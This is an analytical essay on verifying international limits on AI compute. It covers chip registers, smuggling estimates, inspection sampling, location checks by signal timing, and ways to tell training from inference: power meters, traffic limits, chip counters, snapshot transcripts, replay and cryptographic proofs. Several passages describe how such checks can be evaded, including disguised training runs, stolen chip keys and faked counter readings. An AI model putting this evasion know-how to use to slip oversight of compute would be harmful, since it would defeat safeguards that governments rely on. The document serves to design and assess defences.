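Imports and exports cancel out worldwide, so the global balance needs only production, scrapping and what owners hold. Koopmanschap and Barten attempt a similar balance using Epoch AI's figures. They report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

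The 20.2 million figure is in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, so an inspector counting physical chips would get a different total. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, which makes one of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also puts sales through the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that only 12 to 16 million of these were running at the time, because chips take months to get from the seller into a working data center. By that estimate, at least 4 million H100-equivalents were in transit or awaiting installation, several times the million that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

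Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 percent of the stock of AI chips to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with Google alone holding the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Chinese companies had acquired just over 5 percent by legal means. The "Other" category includes specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, national AI projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own hardware. Epoch AI has no list of these owners, though most of them aren't hiding anything.

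Epoch AI estimated these figures from Nvidia's reported revenue, analysts' guesses about its customers and big cloud companies' spending on equipment, not from serial numbers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its sales ranges span about a factor of two, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This error had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the gap that Koopmanschap and Barten are left with.

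The stock has also grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. Shipments of Google's chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The world's stock tripled during 2025, gaining about 13 million H100-equivalents. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as high, the total would pass 50 million by the end of the year, and the same 5 percent gap would be more than 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

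Less is known about where the chips are than about who owns them. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 individual sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten used an earlier version that covered 15 percent.

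### What a million missing chips could do

A million H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic would need about three days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI bases its unit on 8-bit arithmetic, for which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If the developer could train in 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40 percent of rated speed, the run would take about 35 hours.

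Many of the missing chips are probably in small lots with unrelated owners, and a developer can't train a large model on chips it can't connect. But a developer wouldn't need all of them, since about 8,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year in 16-bit arithmetic. If a verifier treated 8,000 chips as its significant quantity, a million chips would be 125 significant quantities. The smallest loss that Rokkasho's annual balance could reliably detect was about 33.

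By this measure, the world's chip accounts are worse than those of Rokkasho, the plant that critics of nuclear safeguards complain about most. But the error at Rokkasho comes from the limits of weighing and chemical analysis, whereas governments could close much of the gap in chips by requiring owners to report what they have. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes adding a notification requirement for AI chips to US export rules.

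The opening stock would be the hardest number to establish, as it was in North Korea. A register could start with newly made chips. If the stock kept tripling every year, chips made before the register began would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. But 8,000 old H100s would still run as fast as before, even as their share of the total shrank.

### How many chips have gone missing on purpose

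The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so some buyers have good reason to keep their chips off any list. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. At the top of the range, China would have more smuggled compute than legally acquired compute.

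Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legal channels or have gone missing. Most of these chips are in two cases. One involves Megaspeed, and in the other, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI lowers the total to account for false allegations and raises it for undiscovered cases, which gives about 530,000. The second starts with sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters have been able to interview dealers. Multiplying the number of dealers by what each one sells gives about 700,000.

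The two results are reassuringly close, but both are estimates. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about 25 percent of diversions, a guess that draws on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and its result varies eightfold across that range.

Inspectors could also compare countries' trade records, as the IAEA does for specialized nuclear equipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but customs records don't identify individual chips, so an inspector would need invoices and serial numbers to trace them.

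### Three hundred checks

Once owners have declared their chips, inspectors don't need to look at every one. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. The formula that nuclear inspectors use for containers gives the number of chips to check for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that isn't there:

n ≈ 100,000 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/1,000</sup>) ≈ 299.1,

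or 300 after rounding up.

| Chips missing, out of 100,000 | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 25,887 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing, so 300 checks would also be enough at a site with a million chips if 10,000 were gone. Inspectors can also treat a company's sites as one population. If a company took 1,000 chips from each of eight 100,000-chip sites, it would have the 8,000 it needs for a year-long run. Three hundred checks spread at random over all eight sites would have a 95 percent chance of detecting the removal.

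The calculation assumes that the company can't predict which chips inspectors will pick. The company therefore has to hand over its complete list before inspectors draw numbers from it. If it learns the draw a day early, it can bring the selected chips back. If inspectors visit the eight sites one after another, it can move the same chips ahead of them, so inspectors would have to visit all eight sites at once, as the IAEA can.

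Chips must also be hard to impersonate. A serial number on a sticker isn't much use, because someone could print a copy and put it on a broken chip. If half of decoys passed inspection, inspectors would need about 600 checks instead of 300, and if nine in ten passed, they would need about 3,000. A cryptographic test would be better. Ansari explains that Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it during manufacture. An inspector could send the chip a random number, and only a chip with the right key could sign it correctly. Ansari rates physical inspections as possible now and chip registers as achievable in the near term, with engineering work but no fundamental research.

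Chips also come in groups, typically eight to a server in the H100 generation. A company that removed 1,000 chips would probably take 125 whole servers, so checking all eight chips in one server would reveal little more than checking one. Inspectors should therefore use their 300 checks on one chip in each of about 300 servers.

Random checks also cover only the chips that the company has declared. The supply-chain balance is what might reveal others.

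After the chips are counted, something has to stop them from leaving. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install security cameras, as the IAEA does. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a $120 million order that a broker placed for a Chinese company. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, but Nvidia's inspectors were there to check that the expensive equipment was properly installed, and Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled.

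### Timing a chip's reply

A verifier could also ask the chips where they are. GPS would not work well, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, because its signals don't get through data center walls and are easy to fake. The favored method sends a message from a server at a known location, called a landmark, and times the chip's signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds can be at most

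d = 150 × t kilometers

away, since the message has to go there and back.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and a landmark in Singapore gets its reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in the right place on a busy network. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further.

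*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares timed signals with other ways of locating chips, including inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips in. It concludes that timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible combination. But it warns that people have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of timed signals.

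One of these is accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In optical fiber, that distance adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is what US export officials mostly want to know, but not always enough to tell Malaysia from Singapore, since Johor Bahru lies just across a narrow strait. A verifier with a register of data centers would also want to know whether a chip was in the declared building or an undeclared one down the road, which only a visit could settle.

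The chip's secret key is another weak point. If someone keeps a smuggled chip in Shenzhen and relays its messages through Malaysia, the extra distance delays its replies. But if they extract the key and put it on an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer can reply on time in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem with remote location checks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose recognizing a chip by small physical quirks in its hardware, which are harder to steal than a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

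The owner can also leave a smuggled chip disconnected from the landmarks, so that it never replies. Like a broken seal on a plutonium store, a missing reply would show inspectors where to look but wouldn't prove anything. CSET expects the system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and doesn't present it as a way to stop smuggling.

Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only have to update the software built into its chips, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET now calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

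The Tech Policy Press article *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without information about the equipment and business around it. Timed signals weaken the first objection, at least for chips whose owners keep them online. The second is harder to answer, because a chip can stay in Malaysia while a customer in another country rents it.

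### Nvidia's tool and the new US rules

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialize in renting out AI chips to run its location software, Fleet Intelligence. The companies can use it to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep verifying shipments at customers' premises, which *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes as physical checks by inspectors to stop illegal diversion.

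Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each counted as 2.5 H100s, they would make up little more than 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The company hasn't said when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to a customer that refuses. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two latest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the millions of older H100s would need another method.

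Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule aimed at companies that get around export controls by using data centers abroad. Chip exporters and data centers must now investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licenses, because the department sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a license. The ownership checks address a risk that signal timing can't, because a chip in the right building may still belong to a front company.

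Congress has not required location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and lawmakers were still considering it at the end of November 2026. According to CSIS, the bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms, which might include periodic location checks, before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a supporter's guide to the bill, says the text rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area.

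### Who runs the check

These measures could produce much of the data that a chip register needs, but they serve one country's export controls. Nvidia makes the chips, sells them, runs the software and inspects the customers, and the results go to the US government. The new requirement doesn't apply to American cloud companies, although most of the world's AI compute is in the US. It also doesn't cover Google's own chips, which make up nearly a fifth of the world's stock, or Huawei's. China would have little reason to accept the results as evidence about its own data centers, and it would learn nothing from them about American ones.

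CSET sees a conflict of interest even in a purely American system, so it recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security operate the landmarks and the servers that collect reports. For a treaty, certification by one government wouldn't be enough, just as the IAEA couldn't keep relying on operators' own instruments.

The timing could be made neutral fairly easily, because a chip can reply to both American and Chinese landmarks, and each government can trust its own clocks. Making the chip's identity neutral is harder, because as long as it depends on a key that the manufacturer installed, every government that relies on the check has to trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy.

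## Checking what declared chips are used for

A company with 100,000 chips could train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days or spend the month answering customers' questions. The chip count would be the same either way, so a verifier needs evidence of what the chips were doing to tell the two apart.

Training and inference leave different traces. During inference, when a model answers a question, chips run data through it in one direction, called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An optimizer update then changes the parameters. In a large training run, chips in different racks also have to exchange a great deal of data to keep these changes consistent.

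Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which is inference. A site that runs only inference could therefore be doing part of a training run.

Inspectors could use five kinds of evidence, ordered here roughly from least to most revealing. Proofs are an exception, because they cover the details of a computation but reveal few of them.

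| Evidence | What inspectors measure | What it can show | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Electricity use of a chip, rack or site | Roughly how much work the chips did, or whether it resembled training | Little at slow readings, possibly a model's design at very fast ones |
| Traffic between racks | The amount of data each rack sends and receives | Whether racks could be training a model together | Data volumes |
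| On-chip counters | How busy, hot and full of data each chip is | Whether a chip's activity resembles training | Patterns of use, but no models or data |
| Records and replay | Samples of recorded computations, run again | What the chips computed | Models, data and customers' messages, unless they stay in a sealed facility |
| Cryptographic proofs | Mathematical evidence about a computation | That the chips did a declared computation correctly | The claim itself, and usually the model's layout |

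### Power draw

A chip's power draw distinguishes training from inference quite well, at least in the laboratory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 downloadable language models and 25 other workloads. Their software classified the recordings as training, inference or other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power during the optimizer update, when the chip is waiting on memory. Keeping only one reading in 256 barely changed the accuracy, so a slower meter might be enough.

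Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 examples of training disguised as inference, using four kinds of disguise. They tested their detector on each kind after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three kinds but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule raised that to at least 98 percent, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so a new disguise might evade detection more often. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

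All these results come from one chip. In a real data center, the verifier would need its own probes at the chips and a way to stop anyone from tampering with them. Fast readings can also reveal more than what kind of work a chip is doing. Other researchers have used electrical and magnetic emissions to recover a model's design and even its parameters, so a company would probably insist that the raw readings never leave the building.

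Power readings could also help inspectors estimate how much work the chips did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a check similar to a nuclear material balance. Inspectors would estimate a site's total computing from sensors such as power meters, subtract the declared computations, and seek an explanation for anything left over.

The error in such a balance is large, because operations differ in how much energy they use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an Nvidia A100, depending mainly on the number format. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range is 1.10 to 2.19. The most work that could go unnoticed is

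hidden work = unexplained energy / energy per hidden operation.

An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the declared work uses 40 percent of that capacity, it could draw anywhere from 137 to 273 watts, a range of 136 watts. Uncertainty about the power the chip uses for everything else adds another 41 watts, for a total of 177. Kimpson and colleagues assume that a hidden operation uses at least 0.51 trillionths of a joule. At that minimum, 177 watts could power about 347 trillion hidden operations per second, or 1.11 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The ratio can exceed 1 because chips run faster in simpler number formats.

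Kimpson and colleagues put the worst case for hidden work at 116% of capacity, though perhaps no real workload could reach it. In a test, they hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest workload could have. They didn't test a whole data center, but if the same share could go unnoticed among 100,000 H100s, the hidden work would equal the output of 41,000 chips, which could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 70 days.

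A verifier can reduce the error with other evidence. Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would lower the worst case to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed. Nobody yet has a deployable way to check the clock speed independently, and if it is unknown, the worst case stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the worst case to 0.059 by adding further conditions, including that any hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads they measured. At 0.059, the hidden work at a 100,000-chip site would take about 16 months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A power meter would then be useful, but mostly because of what inspectors had learned by other means.

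### Traffic between racks

Racks in an AI data center usually share two networks. The backend network carries model updates between racks during training, while the frontend network carries prompts, answers and files. Plan A, the treaty scheme that assumes inspectors monitor every large cluster, would require the backend network to be physically removed from sites that are allowed to run only inference. Since the frontend network is also fast, the verifier would have to limit how much data each rack could send over it.

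Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so sending an update to all of them would take

10<sup>12</sup> bytes / 10<sup>7</sup> bytes per second = 10<sup>5</sup> seconds ≈ 28 hours.

In ordinary training, racks exchange updates after every step. If each step took ten seconds to compute and each exchange took 28 hours, training would be about 10,000 times slower.

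Inference could continue almost as before. Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day, or about one per chip each second. A rack of 72 such chips would handle about 71 requests a second. At 2,000 tokens per request and four bytes per token, that is less than 0.6 megabytes per second. The formatting around the text would add to this, and a service that generated video might need too much bandwidth.

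A traffic limit reveals hardly anything about a company's models or customers, and inspectors can see that a cable is missing. It is less useful against training methods that need little communication. Developers are improving these methods for commercial reasons, and there is little published evidence on how well they work across the thousands of racks in a frontier run. The 10,000-fold slowdown is therefore an upper estimate that will probably shrink. The limit also can't be applied at a site where a company has declared legitimate training, because the racks there need their fast network.

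Periodic memory wipes could make the limit harder to get around. The verifier fills a rack's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it, with a deadline for each reply. If the rack returns them all in time, its memory has no room for anything else, and the operator can reload an approved model. The deadline is meant to catch a rack that keeps the random data on a drive instead, since ordinary working memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds and even a fast solid-state drive takes several thousand. With a daily wipe and a limit of 10 megabytes per second, a rack could take in at most 864 gigabytes between wipes, less than one full update of the trillion-parameter model.

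In 2026, the engineering company Amodo Design ran a first test in which fully wiping a rack took about 24 hours. The verifier still could not be sure of more than 100 terabytes of storage, all of it in the solid-state drives. Wiping a rack this way every day would leave no time for customers. Amodo Design puts the time for wiping only the working memory at about 43 minutes, or 3 percent of a day, which may be tolerable if operators keep drives out of the racks.

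### Counters built into the chip

Nvidia's chips already have counters that measure how busy they are. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Reading the counters gives no access to the model or its data, and it doesn't slow the chip down. A much more detailed profiling tool used by another team made programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

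The detector was right 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the detector, until they had 20 families of disguise. The detector was between 43 and 87 percent accurate on the hardest families when it had not seen the disguises before.

At a site where 100,000 chips were doing only inference, a false-alarm rate of 3 percent would make about 3,000 of them look like they were training at any moment. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that trigger alarms together for weeks, as a large training run would. That works if the errors are random, but if the detector misclassifies one customer's software, it will do so every time, like the scale in a nuclear plant that always reads 0.5 percent low.

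The bigger problem is that the operator controls the chip and could report false readings, or replay readings recorded during an innocent workload. So Rahman and Tajdari's results hold for such an operator only if the chip can protect its counters from tampering. The results are more immediately useful to a cloud company watching its own customers, who don't control the underlying machine. For some runs, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with readings from an external plug meter. A verifier could use a similar comparison to check for false reports.

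*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores how a verifier could look for signs of chip activity without trusting the counters. It uses timing and memory measurements that change with how hard a chip is working. The evidence is statistical, and the measuring program still has to run on the operator's hardware.

A chip could also run its work in a protected area and sign a statement about it, for example that a training run stayed below a compute threshold. Ansari thinks this still needs research before governments could rely on it for AI chips. A rival state would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, as it would with signed location reports.

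### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

Power, traffic and counters give a verifier indirect signs of training. Most proposals to check the training itself build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which combined random chip inspections with a way to test the developer's account of each run.

The scheme relies on hashes, which are short strings of digits calculated from files. Changing a file changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer can therefore hand over a hash today, keep the file secret, and prove later that the file hasn't changed.

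1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer keeps the copy, and the chip stores its hash.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It lists the data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model, and the developer gives the verifier hashes of all this.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each hash.
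4. Inspectors pick a few short segments of the transcript. They start from one saved version, train on the listed data and check that they arrive close to the next saved version.

Inspectors need to repeat only part of a run, since repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. They use a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, to protect the developer's secrets. The inspectors learn only whether the check succeeded and whether the run obeyed the rules. Besides compute, the rules can cover things like the kind of data in the run or the share of reinforcement learning.

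The number of chips to inspect in a year is roughly

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e<sup>−fm</sup>)),

where p is the desired chance of detection, q the share of chips in the forbidden run, f the number of snapshots per chip per day and m the days between inspections. With monthly inspections and a snapshot every ten days, the last bracket is 0.95, the chance that a chip has taken at least one snapshot since the last visit.

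A company with 100,000 H100s could spread a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over a year. Shavit cautiously assumes that chips work at full rated speed, so the run would need only about 3,170 of them, or 3.2 percent. Inspectors would need to check 76 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one with an incriminating snapshot.

| Size of the run | Chips to inspect per year, out of 100,000 |
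|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 76 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | about 760 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | about 7,600 |

A snapshot from early in a run shows only a model that hasn't reached the threshold yet. The calculation therefore applies to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, and a verifier that wanted to catch smaller runs would have to plan for half the amount.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP worldwide, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock has probably passed that, and at 50 million H100-equivalents the same method would need about 390 inspectors. That is still a small organization, but the number would keep rising with the stock of chips.

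The weakest part is the transcript. A developer could try to invent an innocent one that leads to the same snapshot, and Shavit left open how to rule this out reliably. Researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier method that the scheme builds on. Shavit suggested that inspectors keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing how they will examine it. Another gap is that chips do many kinds of work besides AI. Shavit would initially let owners leave some chips out of the logging, and the guarantee wouldn't cover those.

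### Getting the same answer twice

Replay is simplest if the second run gives exactly the same numbers as the first. AI chips round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These small differences can build up during training.

Developers can avoid this with software that fixes the order. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, another AI developer, use such software in their production training. Thinking Machines reports a 5 percent slowdown and DeepSeek a minimal one. But *OVIG* (2026) considers exact replay difficult to deploy in highly optimized training. Its method compares the updates that the two runs calculate and accepts differences small enough to come from honest use of different hardware. This looser test is easier to run, but it gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat.

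*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an intermediate method for checking fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The company records what passes between blocks of the model's layers and gives its client hashes of these records. The client can later choose any block and any stretch of training to be re-run inside protected hardware.

Inference is easier to repeat because each request starts from the same fixed model. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that the operator can keep its usual software if it also records how many requests the chips handled together, which adds one whole number per forward pass. Cankaya demonstrated exact replay on a model with four billion parameters, but the program that imitates the chip's rounding is an early version that isn't built for speed.

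### Recording the traffic and replaying samples

Shavit's scheme needs special logging software that millions of existing chips don't have. Baker and colleagues therefore consider devices that sit outside the chips. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, and inspectors could check whether the data match the work the operator declared. Taps are one of six separate layers of verification in their plan. The others are security features in the chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect each layer to offer meaningful evidence eventually, but warn that a determined state could get around the technical ones until engineers have built and tested them much more thoroughly.

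Cankaya's working paper describes how taps and replay could work between two governments that don't trust each other's electronics. For inference, the tap would sit on the frontend cable of a group of a few hundred chips. It would hash all the traffic that passed and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator would keep the traffic.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching traffic into a sealed room in its own data center. The room holds three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the computation and checks the result. A verdict leaves the room only if all three agree, and the operator sees everything that goes out. An operator who can't produce the traffic fails the check.

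Some of the equipment for monitoring a cluster's network traffic already exists. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt. A tap for copying this traffic is harder to build when neither side trusts the other's processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design in which processors from both sides check each other's hashes. It would have to handle millions of packets per second, and nobody has yet built the complete system and tested it against attacks. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally under 1 percent.

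Checking training would need larger groups of chips or taps on the much faster backend network. Cankaya suggests sampling that traffic at random, but it isn't yet clear whether ordinary optical equipment can do this at the necessary speeds.

The sealed room must also prevent information from leaking out. Cankaya thinks shielding, filters and jamming could limit hidden signals leaving a data center to less than about one kilobit per second. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. But a customer's message or the outline of a new algorithm could leak in seconds, so the room would need much stricter protection than the rest of the building.

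### Limits on each computation

Suppose the replay clusters have 1 percent of a site's compute, and repeating a computation costs ten times as much as doing it the first time. Inspectors can then check one computation in 1,000. The chance of catching at least one of k false computations is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>k</sup>,

which is 63 percent for 1,000 and 95 percent for 3,000. Whether 3,000 undetected computations would matter depends on how big each one can be. A matching replay also shows only that a certain program produced a certain output. If the program and its data stay hidden from the verifier, it may not be able to tell whether the program was training a model.

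In 2026, Reuter and colleagues proposed limiting how much data may enter and leave each computation and how much compute it may use. Every piece of recorded traffic must belong to a computation that starts from a fixed model and fixed software and stays within those limits. The verifier can check the sizes without reading the contents.

A request of a million tokens needs about 2 megabytes of input. A training run on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, needs about a million times as much data. The developer couldn't get around this by dividing the run into small pieces, because each piece would need the latest state of the model. For a model of a trillion parameters or more, that state can be 10 to 20 terabytes, or several million times the size of the request.

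These limits make the 3,000 computations much less worrying. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, processing a million tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Three thousand computations of that size total 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup>. The proposal is too new to have had much outside testing, but under it the verifier would not need to recognize every possible training program.

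### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An operator could prove that an approved model produced a certain answer while hiding the model's parameters and the customer's question. Inspectors' computers would not handle these secrets, so a sealed room would be unnecessary.

The proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. The pass takes about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, or less than half a second at 40 percent of the chip's rated speed, so the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long.

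Proving every request this way would be hopeless, but a verifier can ask for proofs of a random sample. In Cankaya's fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to check one request in 1.6 million. If none failed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. At 17 billion requests a day, that limit would still allow nearly five million violations. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation.

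Current proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips round fractions, so the results don't match exactly. Reproducing the chip's rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. Standard proof systems hide a model's parameters but reveal its layout, including the number of layers, and many companies keep that layout secret.

Proofs that need less computing may come soon. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses the fact that two models with clearly different outputs must also differ in their internal calculations, so a verifier can test only parts of these calculations. Cankaya has since written that proofs could be practical sooner than estimated in the working paper. Most of this progress concerns inference. Training takes far more computing, although developers do it less often and could wait longer for a proof.

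A proof shows that the operator did a declared computation correctly, but not that the chips did nothing else that day. The verifier would still need taps, traffic limits or power readings to check that the declarations were complete.

### Whether totals are enough

Researchers disagree about how much information a verifier needs about chip use. Some would begin with aggregate signals, such as a site's total FLOP or the share of its compute that goes to training. Cloud companies already collect usage data to run their data centers, so they could set up a rough detector soon. A warning would only need to give inspectors a reason to look more closely. This could be enough to build confidence between governments that mainly want an early sign of trouble.

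Cankaya expects measures of total compute to fail against a state determined to cheat, and wants evidence that can identify every forward pass. But Cankaya also has stricter rules in mind, such as allowing only approved models to run, or banning the use of AI for fraud and covert influence campaigns. Total compute is very weak evidence of whether anyone is obeying those rules, but it is the right measure for a rule that developers must declare training runs above a threshold.

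Even for that simpler rule, the measurements mostly support Cankaya's doubts. In tests, disguised work got past the power meter and sometimes the counters too. The sensors are good enough to raise a warning, but they can't clear a state that has worked hard to fool them. Combining two weak signals may work better, because anyone disguising a run would have to fool both, which would usually slow the run.

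Detailed evidence can also produce false alarms. Cankaya argues for sampling on the grounds that a state won't cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain. This argument holds only if a failed check usually means cheating. If inspectors replayed a million computations a day and one in 10,000 failed because of a software fault, they would get 100 false alarms a day, and a cheater could dismiss a real violation as another fault. Cankaya accepts this and wants both sides to measure the rate of innocent failures beforehand and agree on how to investigate them. Automated judgments about what a customer was using a model for would be wrong more often than checks that compare numbers.

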